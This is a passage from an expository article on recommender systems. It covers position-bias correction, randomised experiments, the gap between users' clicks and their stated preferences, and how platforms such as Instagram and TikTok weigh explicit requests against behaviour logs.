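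The app can estimate the propensities with a small experiment. In a random sample of visits, it swaps the stories in positions 1 and 5. If story X gets 100 clicks per 1,000 showings in position 1 and 25 in position 5, the difference must come from the position, because the story is the same. Users therefore look at position 5 a quarter as often as at position 1. The app needs only this ratio, because multiplying every propensity by the same number wouldn't change the order of the stories.

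Joachims and colleagues first tested their method on clicks simulated from search results that people had rated. About a third of the clicks fell on irrelevant results. A program that ignored position bias hardly improved as it received more clicks, because more data reduces random error but not the bias. A program that corrected for the bias performed nearly as well as one trained directly on all the ratings.

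They then used the method in a working search engine for scientific articles, estimating the propensities from a week of swaps and training on three weeks of clicks. The test mixed results from two rankings in one list and recorded which ranking drew more clicks. The corrected ranking won 95 searches against the uncorrected one, lost 60 and tied 102. This shows that the correction can help in practice, though the test also judged the result by clicks.

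### When the correction fails

The correction also magnifies random error. In the example, the standard error is about 0.025 for Y's corrected rate and 0.009 for X's, so 1,000 showings are just enough to suggest that Y is better. With 100 showings and four clicks, Y's rate would still be 0.16, but its standard error would be 0.08, and the order would be little better than a guess. In the simulations by Joachims and colleagues, the uncorrected program did better when there were few clicks. They reduced the problem by setting a minimum propensity, which limits the weight of any one click but brings back some of the bias.

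The result also depends on the estimated propensities. If users looked at position 5 half the time, Y's corrected rate would be 0.08 and X would stay ahead. The two stories tie at a propensity of 0.4. Joachims and colleagues found it safer to overestimate small propensities than to underestimate them, because an estimate that is far too low makes a story with a few stray clicks look successful.

The method also assumes that the chance of looking depends only on position, and that after looking, the chance of a click depends only on the story. The second assumption is wrong if people click on the first story because they trust the ranking, or if a story looks better next to dull ones. The correction also works only if every suitable story has some chance of being seen. It can't help with a story the app never showed, because there are no clicks to weight. This *exposure bias* is more serious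 than position bias for the news-app user if the app has stopped showing her science stories altogether.

Many companies try to avoid swaps by estimating the effect of position from their ordinary logs. They often use a *two-tower model*, which consists of two neural networks. One gives item *i* a relevance score γᵢ and the other gives position *k* a score θₖ, and the model predicts

P(click) = σ(θₖ + γᵢ), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*).

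Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, worked out when such a model can separate the two scores. Suppose Y appears only in position 5, and no other story appears there. Adding any amount to the score for position 5 and subtracting the same amount from Y's score leaves the predicted clicks unchanged. The log is therefore equally consistent with Y being a good story in a place where few people look and with Y being a mediocre story that most people see, and more data of the same kind wouldn't settle which is true.

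Hager and colleagues showed two ways to separate an item's suitability from the effect of its position. The system can show the same item in different positions. It need not try every combination, as long as shared items link all the positions, directly or indirectly. Alternatively, if the model scores items by their features, it can use similar items that appeared in different positions. Even then, a log from a non-random ranking can amplify errors if the model describes users' behaviour imperfectly.

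Tests of these corrections often use easier data than real systems produce. According to *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025), researchers usually assume logs in which position is unrelated to relevance, whereas real systems put the results they predict are most relevant at the top.

*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (2024) used real logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu and found no clear improvement from the standard corrections for click bias. Every model trained on clicks also did worse on expert ratings than simple methods such as BM25, which scores pages by how well their words match the query. This was true even of models that had the BM25 score as an input. The corrections may have failed to remove the bias, or users may have clicked for reasons that the experts didn't consider. Even a perfect correction would only estimate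 how often people would click on a result if they saw it.

### Randomised exposure and recommender logs

A system can avoid much of this difficulty by deciding at random what to show. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, compare data from such randomized experiments with ordinary recommender logs. Their main source is an archive of headline tests that the news site Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. In the tests they used, each visitor saw one of several headlines at random, with the same article, picture and opening paragraph. Any difference in click rates beyond chance must therefore come from the wording. In one test, a headline about a superhero with a mental illness drew clicks in 1.20% of showings, and another for the same article drew clicks in 0.27%.

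Jung and An also use MIND, a log from Microsoft's MSN news service, where a recommender chose which articles each reader saw, partly from its earlier estimates of what would appeal to them. An article's click rate in such a log depends on where, when and to whom it was shown, as well as on its appeal. If the news app inferred last spring that its user likes celebrity news, her autumn log will contain many celebrity stories from the top of the screen and a few science stories from the bottom. A new model trained on that log may partly learn the old model's choices, and what she saw may also have changed her tastes.

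Jung and An trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on the Upworthy results and tested it on 2,892 later pairs of headlines. It picked the headline with more clicks 86.5% of the time. With a quarter of the training data, it was right 77.8% of the time, so more data helped, unlike the additional biased clicks in the simulation by Joachims and colleagues. The pairs were fairly easy because Jung and An included only headlines with clearly different click rates.

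They also used KuaiRand, a dataset from a short-video platform that inserted random videos into people's feeds. The task was to predict which of two such videos, similar in length and shown to the same person on the same day, that person had watched for longer. A video's past record in the ordinary recommended feed gave the right answer 53.6% of the time, barely better than chance. A model trained on the videos' captions did only slightly better, at 56.2%, so the outcome may have depended mostly on the viewer or on things that captions leave out. The first result therefore doesn't prove that popularity in a recommended feed is a poor guide to appeal.

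Randomisation has drawbacks too. Users get worse rankings while the experiment runs, so Joachims and colleagues swapped only two results in each ranking instead of shuffling the whole list. A test also supports conclusions only about what it varied. The Upworthy archive records total clicks for each headline and nothing about individual readers, so it can't show which headlines suit which readers. Randomisation can also go wrong. Jung and An discarded more than six months of tests because the archive's maintainers had found an imbalance in how visitors were assigned.

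Researchers without randomised data can at least compare similar items. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) uses votes on answers from a question-and-answer platform. Because vote totals depend on traffic, the writer's reputation and the platform's recommender, the paper ranks each answer only against other answers to the same question. This removes the advantage of answering a popular question, but not the advantage of being a well-known writer.

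### What logs can reveal without asking

Logs still provide evidence that would be hard to get any other way. Once a user agrees to data collection, she supplies the data without further effort. Even people who never customise a menu or describe their ideal feed leave a record of what they use. Joachims and colleagues add that logs cost little to collect, are up to date, and can be used where outside judges can't. For example, a company can't ask experts which of a person's private emails best answers her search, but it can record which one she opens.

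A click also comes from the person who made the search, who knows what she was looking for. If she searches for "mercury", her click is evidence of whether she meant the planet or the metal. A hired judge would have to guess how many people mean each.

Logs can also reveal tastes that users couldn't name. The numbers in Hu and colleagues' model have no labels such as "science" or "comedy", because training finds whatever patterns help to predict viewing. The news-app user might enjoy stories about careful plans that go wrong, such as a failed polar expedition, a bridge that closed after two days and a disastrous opera premiere. She probably wouldn't request this as a topic, and no editor has created a section for it. But if other people open the same mixture of stories, the system can recommend the next one to her.

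Hu and colleagues found that about 27% of the shows people watched for the first time had been in the top 1% of their recommendations. They could also calculate how much each past viewing had contributed to a recommendation. In three examples from one user, the five most important shows accounted for only 35 to 40% of the recommendation's score. The rest came from many smaller contributions that the user would have struggled to list. Beyond a minimal amount of viewing, more history barely improved the predictions. Hu and colleagues suspected this was because the heaviest viewing histories came from shared televisions and combined several people's tastes.

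Behavioural records can contain information that a much larger model lacks. Jung and An trained a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters on the Upworthy clicks, and it picked the winning headline 83.2% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a leading commercial model, picked the winner from the same pairs 72.1% of the time without that training. Jung and An did not question human readers, so their result doesn't show how well people could predict their own clicks.

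It is harder to measure whether systems learn more from such behaviour or from what users say. A seven-day experiment in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) comes close to measuring this. A short-video platform kept its existing model for one group of users and gave another group the same model with an added component that learned from questionnaire answers. The second group reported more satisfaction and less dissatisfaction, spent more time watching, and gave more likes and comments.

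On this platform, using people's answers did not reduce engagement. The paper also takes the longer watch time as a sign of lasting value to users, which a week's data can't establish. The experiment measures the benefit of adding answers to an existing system, and doesn't compare a model trained only on answers with one trained only on behaviour. Scoring that comparison by clicks or by another questionnaire would favour whichever model was trained on that kind of data.

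## Why people's clicks and their stated wishes differ

The news-app user asked for science stories, yet she mostly opens stories about celebrities. The app may be partly responsible through exposure bias, since she can't open science stories it never shows her. But people also go against their stated wishes when both options are in front of them. A common explanation is that they click on impulse and later wish they hadn't. Two mathematical models show what would follow if this were true, and several recent studies have measured the gap between clicks and stated wishes.

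### One user, two decision makers

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. She may want more, or she may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who goes only by how much she ate will refill it either way. The platform in their model is in a similar position. Its operators want users to benefit and don't care about advertising money, but they can observe only how long people stay. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading behaviour.

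The model treats each user as two decision makers. *System 1* is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of her, while *system 2* is reflective and looks ahead. A visit works like this:

1. System 2 estimates what the visit will be worth, and she goes only if the answer is positive.
2. While system 2 is interested, each item gives her an average value *v̄*. It also costs her *W*, the value of what she could have done with the time.
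3. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability *q*. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it, but each still costs *W*.
4. Each item has a probability *p* of appealing to system 1. If it does, she moves on to the next item without thinking. Once system 2 has lost interest, she leaves at the first item that doesn't appeal to system 1.

Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the *moreishness* of the content, like that of a snack that makes people want one more.

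A visit therefore has a part that she wants, which lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and an overrun of *p*/(1 − *p*) items. Her expected number of items is

E[*T*] = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

and her expected benefit, as long as it is positive, is

E[*S*] = (*v̄* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The platform can measure *T* but not *S*. Suppose each item is worth 1.5 to her while she is interested, and her time costs 1 per item:

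| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |

Visits grow from 10 items to 14 whether the content has become more interesting or only harder to put down. She benefits if it is more interesting, but loses most of the benefit she had if it is only harder to put down. If *p* rises slightly above 0.83, the visit is no longer worth making and she stops coming altogether, though the platform's figures would have improved steadily until then. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that produces the most use leaves the user with no benefit.

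Tempting content can also be good, though. If items became more valuable as they became more moreish, with *v̄* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*, her benefit would rise from 5 to a peak of 6 at *p* = 0.5 and then fall to zero near *p* = 0.9. Her visits would get longer throughout, so their length would not show when the platform stopped helping her and started harming her.

These results assume that items come at random from a pool that doesn't change in response to what the user does, and that she can accurately estimate what a visit is worth. They also assume that her interest ends all at once, although the paper shows that users behave much the same if it fades gradually.

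The most important assumption is that only what system 2 values counts as a benefit in the formula for *S*. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat the reflective set as the "actual" one and the impulses as obstacles to it.

Enjoying a silly video is arguably a benefit too, and a person who resolves to read only science may be stricter with herself than she needs to be. Counting that enjoyment would change the result in the example. If each item in the overrun gave her pleasure worth 1, the pleasure would make up for the time it took, and more moreish content would do her no harm. If the pleasure were worth more than 1, longer visits would benefit her more.

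One defence of siding with system 2 is that people often do so themselves. The paper notes that people who publicly announce they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest users. But this is weak evidence about people who stay longer than they planned and don't mind. Behaviour alone can't settle whose preferences count, a limit that a later section discusses more generally. The model shows that use can rise while reflective benefit falls, but not how often this happens.

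### Training an algorithm by refusing

In that model the user's reflective side has few options besides staying away or leaving when it can. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives her a way to change what the platform shows her. An algorithm recommends items one at a time to maximise the time she spends on them. Her system 2 decides whether to open each item, and her system 1 determines how long she stays once she has opened it. Users first commit to a strategy, such as opening gossip one time in five. The algorithm then chooses the recommendations that maximise time spent, given how users behave. Economists call a game with this order of moves a *Stackelberg game*.

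Suppose a user watches a celebrity video for 10 minutes on average and a science video for 4, but benefits more from the science video. If she opens every video she is shown, an algorithm that maximises watch time will show her the celebrity video, because it yields 6 more minutes each time.

Now suppose she always opens B but opens A only a fraction *f* of the time. Showing A then brings 10*f* minutes on average, so B, at 4 minutes, brings more only if *f* is below 0.4. If she opens A 30% of the time, it brings 3 minutes and B becomes the better choice. But if she opens it half the time, it still brings 5 minutes, so she could cut her use of celebrity videos by half and see no difference in her feed.

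The algorithm also has to infer what kind of user she is, and other people's behaviour affects that inference. If enough users get more out of A than B, the algorithm will show A to anyone it has little data on. Shirali proves that in this case the user's best strategy is either to refuse A every time or to give in and always open it.

Which is better depends on how far ahead she looks. Suppose A is worth 3 to her and B is worth 4. People who prefer A never refuse it in this model, so a single refusal identifies her. If she refuses A now, she gets nothing this time and 4 each time afterwards. If she gives in, she gets 3 every time. Let γ be the weight she gives to the next recommendation relative to the current one. Refusing is worthwhile if 4γ > 3. Shirali expresses this as an *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many recommendations she takes into account. It must be longer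 than the *critical horizon*:

*r*(B) / (*r*(B) − *r*(A)) = 4 / (4 − 3) = 4 recommendations,

where *r* is what an item is worth to her. If A were worth 3.8, the critical horizon would be 20 recommendations, because she would gain only 0.2 from each later recommendation and would need many of them to make up for the first refusal. With a shorter horizon than this, she ends up watching what suits the algorithm's objective.

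A small, costly signal makes this easier. Suppose she can press a button that does nothing for her directly and costs her 0.2 in effort. A person who preferred A would have no reason to press it, so the press shows what kind of user she is. She then no longer needs to refuse A outright to make her preference clear. She can open it just under 40% of the time, which is worth about 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to her, or 1 after subtracting the effort. Steering the algorithm now costs her 2 in the first round instead of 3. The critical horizon becomes

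(*r*(B) − (0.4*r*(A) − *c*)) / (*r*(B) − *r*(A)) = (4 − 1) / 1 = 3 recommendations,

where *c* is the cost of the signal. The button stops helping if pressing it costs her 1.2 or more. An extra click would normally cost much less than that, so a "Not interested" button could serve this purpose.

Shirali gives the example of someone who opens a music service at work to hear calm music but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. If the service plays the singer, she listens for a long time and gets less done. In the evening, she may want exactly those songs. In the model, she is a different type of user on each occasion, so her "true interest" can change from one session to the next. Shirali applies the same idea to a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress.

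The game unrealistically assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows every type's strategy. The people Li and colleagues interviewed did skip videos on purpose to train their feeds, but they could only guess how the system would respond. The numbers are therefore more useful for showing what makes steering hard than for predicting how long it takes. Both models also assume, rather than test, that impulse is the reason for the gap.

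### Measuring the gap

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, measured wishes and reactions in one short survey. US social media users aged 18 to 24 had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react to them as they normally would. Some posts came from trusted news outlets, fact-checkers and science magazines, and others from unreliable outlets, conspiracy sites and strongly partisan pages. The participants then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to the high-quality sources, but they hadn't reacted to those sources any more than to the low-quality ones.

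The final analysis covers only 20 people. It can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers wanted to interview people who had one and excluded four who didn't. Participants were also in a hurry in the first task and were told to act instinctively, while in the second they had time to think about an ideal. The study shows that a person's quick reactions and considered choices can differ, but its design encouraged them to differ.

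In the interviews, participants chose and ranked posts from a pool of 15 for one of three fictional users. Their feeds resembled a ranking by Facebook engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did. Four participants, however, built feeds close to an engagement-driven one. Two did so deliberately, thinking as a social media company would. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable. So even someone who isn't acting on impulse can fail to act on a wish because they can't recognise what would satisfy it.

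In a real app, people's clicks match their stated wishes less closely than a simple comparison suggests. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, used logs from a mobile news app from January to June 2026. Users had selected the news categories that interested them, and 698 of them had clicks that Park could match to articles. For 77% of these 698 users, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests.

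Much of this agreement would occur by chance. When Park gave each user someone else's list of interests, the figure was still 62%. With random lists of the same length, based on how common each category was, it was 55%. These figures are high partly because users' tastes overlap, with a single category receiving 69% of all clicks. The users' own lists contain information, but they improve on chance by only about 16 to 22 percentage points.

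Park also compared each user's whole list with the three categories that user clicked most, using the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of categories in both lists divided by the number in either. If the news-app user chose science, politics, travel and health, but mostly clicked on celebrity, politics and local stories, the two lists would share one category out of six, a score of 0.17. The average in the audit was 0.23, compared with 0.14 to 0.16 by chance.

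A user can score low even when every click matches a stated interest. For example, someone who selected ten categories and clicked on only three of them would score 0.3. Sparse records also lowered the scores. The third of users with the poorest match had a median of two clicks, and the average score among people with at least ten clicks was 0.31. The gap remains among more active users, but it is smaller than the overall average suggests.

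In the most detailed of these studies, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter.

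The comparison feed came mostly from accounts that users had chosen to follow, so the differences mainly reflect what the algorithm added. An earlier version of the paper, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), reports that the tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

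Readers did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked, although earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform when they had the algorithmic feed. The algorithm's tweets made readers feel happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious, which the researchers had not predicted.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the tweets that user said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but it may have reinforced users' existing views by showing them more content that agreed with their side. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the feeds participants chose were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking. However, participants were choosing for fictional people from a deliberately balanced pool, so the result is weak evidence that people would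 choose equally mixed feeds for themselves.

The Twitter audit compared users' answers with an algorithm's choices but didn't record what the users clicked on. Part of the gap could therefore come from the algorithm's mistakes, or from how it weights different kinds of engagement. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) could examine this in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* because they collected some of their participants' reactions. They recruited 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. A language model labelled the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring for others, and the researchers compared these with the values participants said they held.

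The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The algorithm's choices from among those posts tended to go against their values, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

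People's likes and reposts correlated with their values, at between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on party and type of reaction. Their replies were almost uncorrelated with their values, at 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. Replies were rare, but X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The algorithm could therefore promote posts that people argue with over posts they approve of. Epstein and colleagues say this explanation is consistent with their findings but still needs a causal test. The data on individual reactions are also thin, with 961 reactions from 149 people, and only 6.8% of those reactions were replies.

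### Competing explanations

The remedy for the news-app user depends on which explanation is correct. If she opens celebrity stories on impulse, the app might show her fewer of them. If she asked for science because it sounded more respectable, her clicks may be the better guide. If she wants gossip on the train and science at home, the app should account for time and place. She may also have forgotten which boxes she ticked, or not realize how much gossip she reads. Or she may have ticked "science" because it was the closest box to a more specific interest, such as space exploration, that the app rarely covers.

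The studies differ in which of these explanations they can rule out as the cause of the gaps they found:

| Explanation | Mock feed | News app | Twitter audit | X audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse | no | no | no | no |
| Flattering self-report | partly | no | no | no |
| Context | no | no | partly | no |
| Poor memory | yes | no | yes | mostly |
| Narrow or crude survey categories | no | no | mostly | no |

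Poor memory is the easiest explanation to exclude. In the mock-feed study and the Twitter audit, people answered with the posts in front of them, so they didn't have to remember what they had read. Participants in the X audit described their values and didn't have to recall their feeds, though they may have misjudged themselves. In the news app, users may have chosen their interests months before some of the clicks. They could revise the list, but the app kept only the latest version, so Park couldn't tell whether a mismatched click came before or after a change.

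Crude categories may also have distorted the news audit's results. A box labelled "politics" can't show whether a user wants election results or opinion pieces. The Twitter audit mostly avoids this problem by asking about one tweet at a time. But its question was about tweets "like" the one on screen and named the author, so some people may have answered about the author in general.

The mock-feed study used different posts for the reactions and the coins, with only one or two posts of each kind, so a participant may have found one fact-check more interesting than another. The X audit has the opposite problem because its categories are very broad. Someone who values caring for others may not want to read posts about it and might prefer football scores.

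It is harder to rule out that people give answers they think reflect well on them. This is one reason economists have traditionally trusted choices more than answers. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by using coins and by not labelling any posts as low-quality. In the interviews, they had people choose for a fictional user. But people asked about an "ideal" feed may still describe the reader they would like to be.

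Milli and colleagues asked their question directly, and some users may have been reluctant to admit that they enjoyed angry tweets. But the participants also seem to have favoured tweets from their own side, which people trying to look fair-minded would be unlikely to do. This is slight evidence that wanting to look good isn't the whole explanation. Users of the news app had a practical reason to be honest, since their selections could affect the news they got, but Park couldn't check whether they were.

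Context affects what people click on. In the news audit, 65% of clicks came through headline sections, where the app puts stories in front of people, and only 14% through category pages. A user's most-clicked category had more weight in her profile when she reached it through a category page (0.195) than through headlines (0.122). People who go looking for a topic seem to act more in line with their stated interests than people who take what is on the screen. However, different kinds of people may favour each route, and big news events also attract clicks from people who normally ignore a subject. In the Twitter audit, each person judged tweets from both feeds in the same session, which reduces this problem but can't remove it, because answering a survey is a different situation from scrolling on a phone.

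None of the studies can rule out impulse or isolate its effect. The mock-feed study comes closest to isolating it, but it combined a time limit with an instruction to act instinctively. If the gap came only from acting without thinking, likes, which take a single tap, should depart from people's values more than replies, which people have to write. The X audit found the opposite. People may write replies impulsively, in anger, but they may also have good reasons to argue with posts they dislike. A system that treats a reply defending someone's values as approval of the post would misread a deliberate act.

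Platforms' experience with surveys indirectly supports the two-system model. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using people's survey answers about individual posts in ranking can bring users back more often. Kleinberg and colleagues would predict this, since in their model the reflective side decides whether to visit. But people might also return because the answers corrected ordinary errors in the platform's predictions. To separate impulse from the other explanations, researchers would need to show people comparable posts with and without time to think, ask the same question each time, and check later which choices they still endorsed.

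## What happens when a user's instruction conflicts with the log

The news app's user asks for science but opens celebrity stories. The app has to fill the top slot every morning, even if nobody knows why her request and her behaviour differ. Its designers could add the two signals together, let her request override the log, or show her what the log contains and let her decide.

### Adding the signals together

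Suppose the app gives every story two scores between 0 and 1. One score, *e*, predicts how likely she is to engage with the story, and the other, *m*, measures how well it matches her request. The app then ranks stories by

score = (1 − *w*)*e* + *wm*,

where *w* is the weight of the request. Story A, about a celebrity, has an engagement score of 0.9 and a match of 0.1. Story B, about a comet, has 0.5 and 0.9. A's total is 0.9 − 0.8*w* and B's is 0.5 + 0.4*w*, so B comes out ahead only if *w* is more than one third.

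| Weight of the request | Story A | Story B | Top slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.58 | A |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.62 | A |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.66 | B |

At a weight of 0.3, the request shrinks A's lead from 0.40 to 0.04, but the user still sees the same story at the top. She can't tell whether the app gave her request too little weight to move another story to the top, misinterpreted it or never applied it.

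The weight she needs also depends on her habits. If A leads by Δ*e* on engagement and B leads by Δ*m* on match, the request changes the order only when *w* exceeds Δ*e*/(Δ*e* + Δ*m*). If her celebrity habit were stronger, with engagement scores of, say, 1.0 for A and 0.2 for B, the request would need a weight above one half. A platform that sets one weight for everybody will therefore respond more readily to requests from people with weak habits than from people with strong ones, who may need the control more.

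A weighted sum suits requests about degree, such as "more science", because an unusually appealing celebrity story can still get through. It also limits the damage when the system misreads a request. CTRL-Rec uses a weighted sum. But a sum can't enforce a ban. Even with a weight of 0.4 on the match, a celebrity story with an engagement score of 1 and a match of 0 would score 0.60 and rank above a science story with an engagement score of 0.3 and a match of 0.9, which would score 0.54.

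### Letting the statement override the log

Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, describe a system that Meta uses on Instagram and Facebook, in which a user's explicit edits outrank anything the system infers later. It works on a list of interests in plain language:

1. *Propose.* A language model reads the user's recent activity and suggests interests, such as "reality TV".
2. *Check.* The system looks for events in her own history that support each suggestion. The researchers settled on a minimum of three.
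3. *Display.* It shows her a ranked selection of the interests that remain.
4. *Edit.* She can add an interest, such as "painting", or remove one. An interest she adds needs no support from her history.
5. *Protect the edit.* The system stores her edits separately from the inferred list, so new activity can't undo them. Inferred interests may expire when the evidence for them fades, but hers stay until she changes them.

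Users often had good reason to make corrections. In a review, 393 people rated 7,261 displayed interests and judged about 88.5% of them accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% reflected things they had viewed without being personally interested, and 29% reflected passing interests. In those cases, the log had correctly recorded what they viewed, but the system was wrong to infer an interest from it.

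The override applies to the user model, which the system still has to turn into a feed. When someone adds "painting", CLEAR searches for painting videos to add to the candidates, temporarily raises their scores, and may reserve a few top positions for them. Guo and colleagues don't say how much the scores rise or how many positions are reserved. So an edit that outranks every inference in the user model may still have to compete with predicted engagement for most positions in the feed.

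Meta measured how often this worked on Instagram. On the day people declared new interests, the average user received at least one matching video for 79.6% of them, counting only users who went on to watch more than ten videos. One video is a low bar, and some would have arrived anyway. In a randomised experiment, the researchers removed parts of the system one after another and recorded how far same-day delivery fell:

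| Part removed | Fall in delivery (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Temporary score increases | 8.7 |
| Reserved top positions | 11.1 |
| Search for matching videos | 13.7 |
| All of these | 33.5 |

The individual figures depend on the order of removal, but the total shows that a declaration has an effect. The search made the largest difference in this order, which fits the fact that no weight in the weighted sum can promote a story that isn't among the candidates.

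A request to remove an interest is harder to enforce. Instagram's existing filter blocks groups of videos it has classed together, so a similar video from another group can get through. With an added penalty for similar videos, the share of removed interests that reappeared fell by 11.8% on the same day and by 24.0% after 28 days. Guo and colleagues don't report how many still came back. So even if the user's statement takes priority, the system must still decide which videos the statement covers, much as it must with a rule against "celebrity stories".

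CLEAR also keeps a user who asks for painting from getting a feed of nothing else, which scoring items one by one can't do. It counts how much of each interest the user has recently seen, holds back further videos when the count is high and looks for more when it falls. Meta's measure of days when one topic flooded the feed was 15.4% lower than with an older version that updated its counts once a day. However, after an initial period, an interest must also pass a "recent-view threshold" to keep its dedicated supply of videos. A declared interest therefore seems to lose some support if the user rarely watches it, which would give the log back some of its influence.

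Users' reactions to the videos they requested also show a conflict between statements and behaviour. Users liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched their declared interests and 9.90% of the others. But they skipped the matching ones within three seconds slightly more often, and spent 10% less time on each. A designer who uses likes as the label would conclude that the declarations improved the feed, but using viewing time would lead to the opposite conclusion. These comparisons were not randomised, so the videos may have differed in other ways, such as length.

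### Showing the user the evidence

CLEAR shows users its inferences about them, but a system can also show them the logged behaviour itself. Alves, Duarte and colleagues (2026) studied this option for software layout in *Exploring the Role of Interaction Data to Empower End-User Decision-Making*. They interviewed 12 people, half of whom had designed or developed interfaces professionally, about an imaginary tool called UIPulse. The interviews used printed pictures of the tool's screens and invented data.

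The basic version of UIPulse showed only records of use, including heatmaps of where a person clicked most. Other versions added written suggestions, previews of a changed layout that the user could accept, or changes based on people with similar habits. In every version, the user made the final decision.

Nine of the twelve participants found possible improvements from the records alone, such as moving a frequently clicked button. But most lacked the confidence to act on the data and preferred the previews, as long as they could reject, undo or adjust them. They wanted the data mainly to check the system's reasons. One participant found the data hard to interpret and preferred being guided by suggestions to having to understand heatmaps. Another pointed out that people select text while reading without meaning anything by it, so a user who sees her own log can dismiss a misleading record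 that a program would count.

UIPulse also displayed estimates of whether a change was worth the effort. In one example, a change would take four minutes to make and save three seconds per visit, so the user would recover the time after 80 visits. Participants liked these estimates and asked for versions that reflected how often they used the software. The researchers had based the figures on earlier observations of people doing similar tasks, not on individual users' data.

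The news app could use the same approach. It might show its user this message: "You asked for science. Last week you opened 20 of the 40 celebrity stories we showed you and 8 of the 40 science stories. Would you like to change your feed?" She could confirm her request, drop it, or ask for science at home and celebrity stories on the train. Her answer would give the app information that neither the request nor the log contained.

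This is a harder use than the one Alves and colleagues studied. Their participants could assume that everyone wants a button within easy reach, so they only needed the data to identify which button. The news-app user can't learn from her clicks whether she should want to read about celebrities. The app's framing may also influence her. If it mentioned her 20 celebrity stories but not the 32 minutes she spent on science, her request would look less sincere. Before the interviewer mentioned personalisation, most participants thought the data could help them change their own habits, and hadn't considered changing the software. Some news-app users might likewise leave their request unchanged and try to click differently. The participants discussed invented data about fictional people, so the study can't show how often anyone would consult such a display in daily use.

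### What happens after someone presses "Not interested"

Platforms rarely publish how they combine these signals, so outside researchers have to infer it from what the feed does. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), Kaplan, Patel and colleagues did this for TikTok's main feed using automated accounts. They recorded the messages that one account's app sent to TikTok as it watched and skipped videos, then replayed them from new accounts so that TikTok had the same viewing history for each. In a check, the feeds of four clones contained about as many cooking videos as the original's, and far more than those of new accounts without the replayed history.

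The researchers studied interests in cooking, fitness and sports betting. To create each interest, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, and scrolled through 200 videos in the main feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. A language model classified each video as on or off topic from the text attached to it. The feed adapted quickly. Videos on the topic made up 44.5% of the 200 for cooking and betting, and 38% for fitness. For accounts that skipped everything, the share was 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% for each of the others.

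A separate test on cooking compared three ways of behaving after this, with two cloned accounts for each. Every account went through another 200 videos:

| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% |

The accounts that pressed the button watched each cooking video first, so they gave TikTok contradictory signals about the same video. The button clearly outweighed the viewing in this test. Pressing it reduced cooking videos to a level statistically indistinguishable from that in the feed of an account with no such history.

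The main experiment repeated the comparison between skipping videos and pressing "Not interested" in fifteen runs, five each for cooking, fitness and betting. In each run, two clones skipped every video, and two others watched the videos on the topic and then pressed the button. Both methods made the topic appear less often over time. The button worked significantly better in ten runs, three for cooking, three for fitness and four for betting. In the other five, skipping worked about as well.

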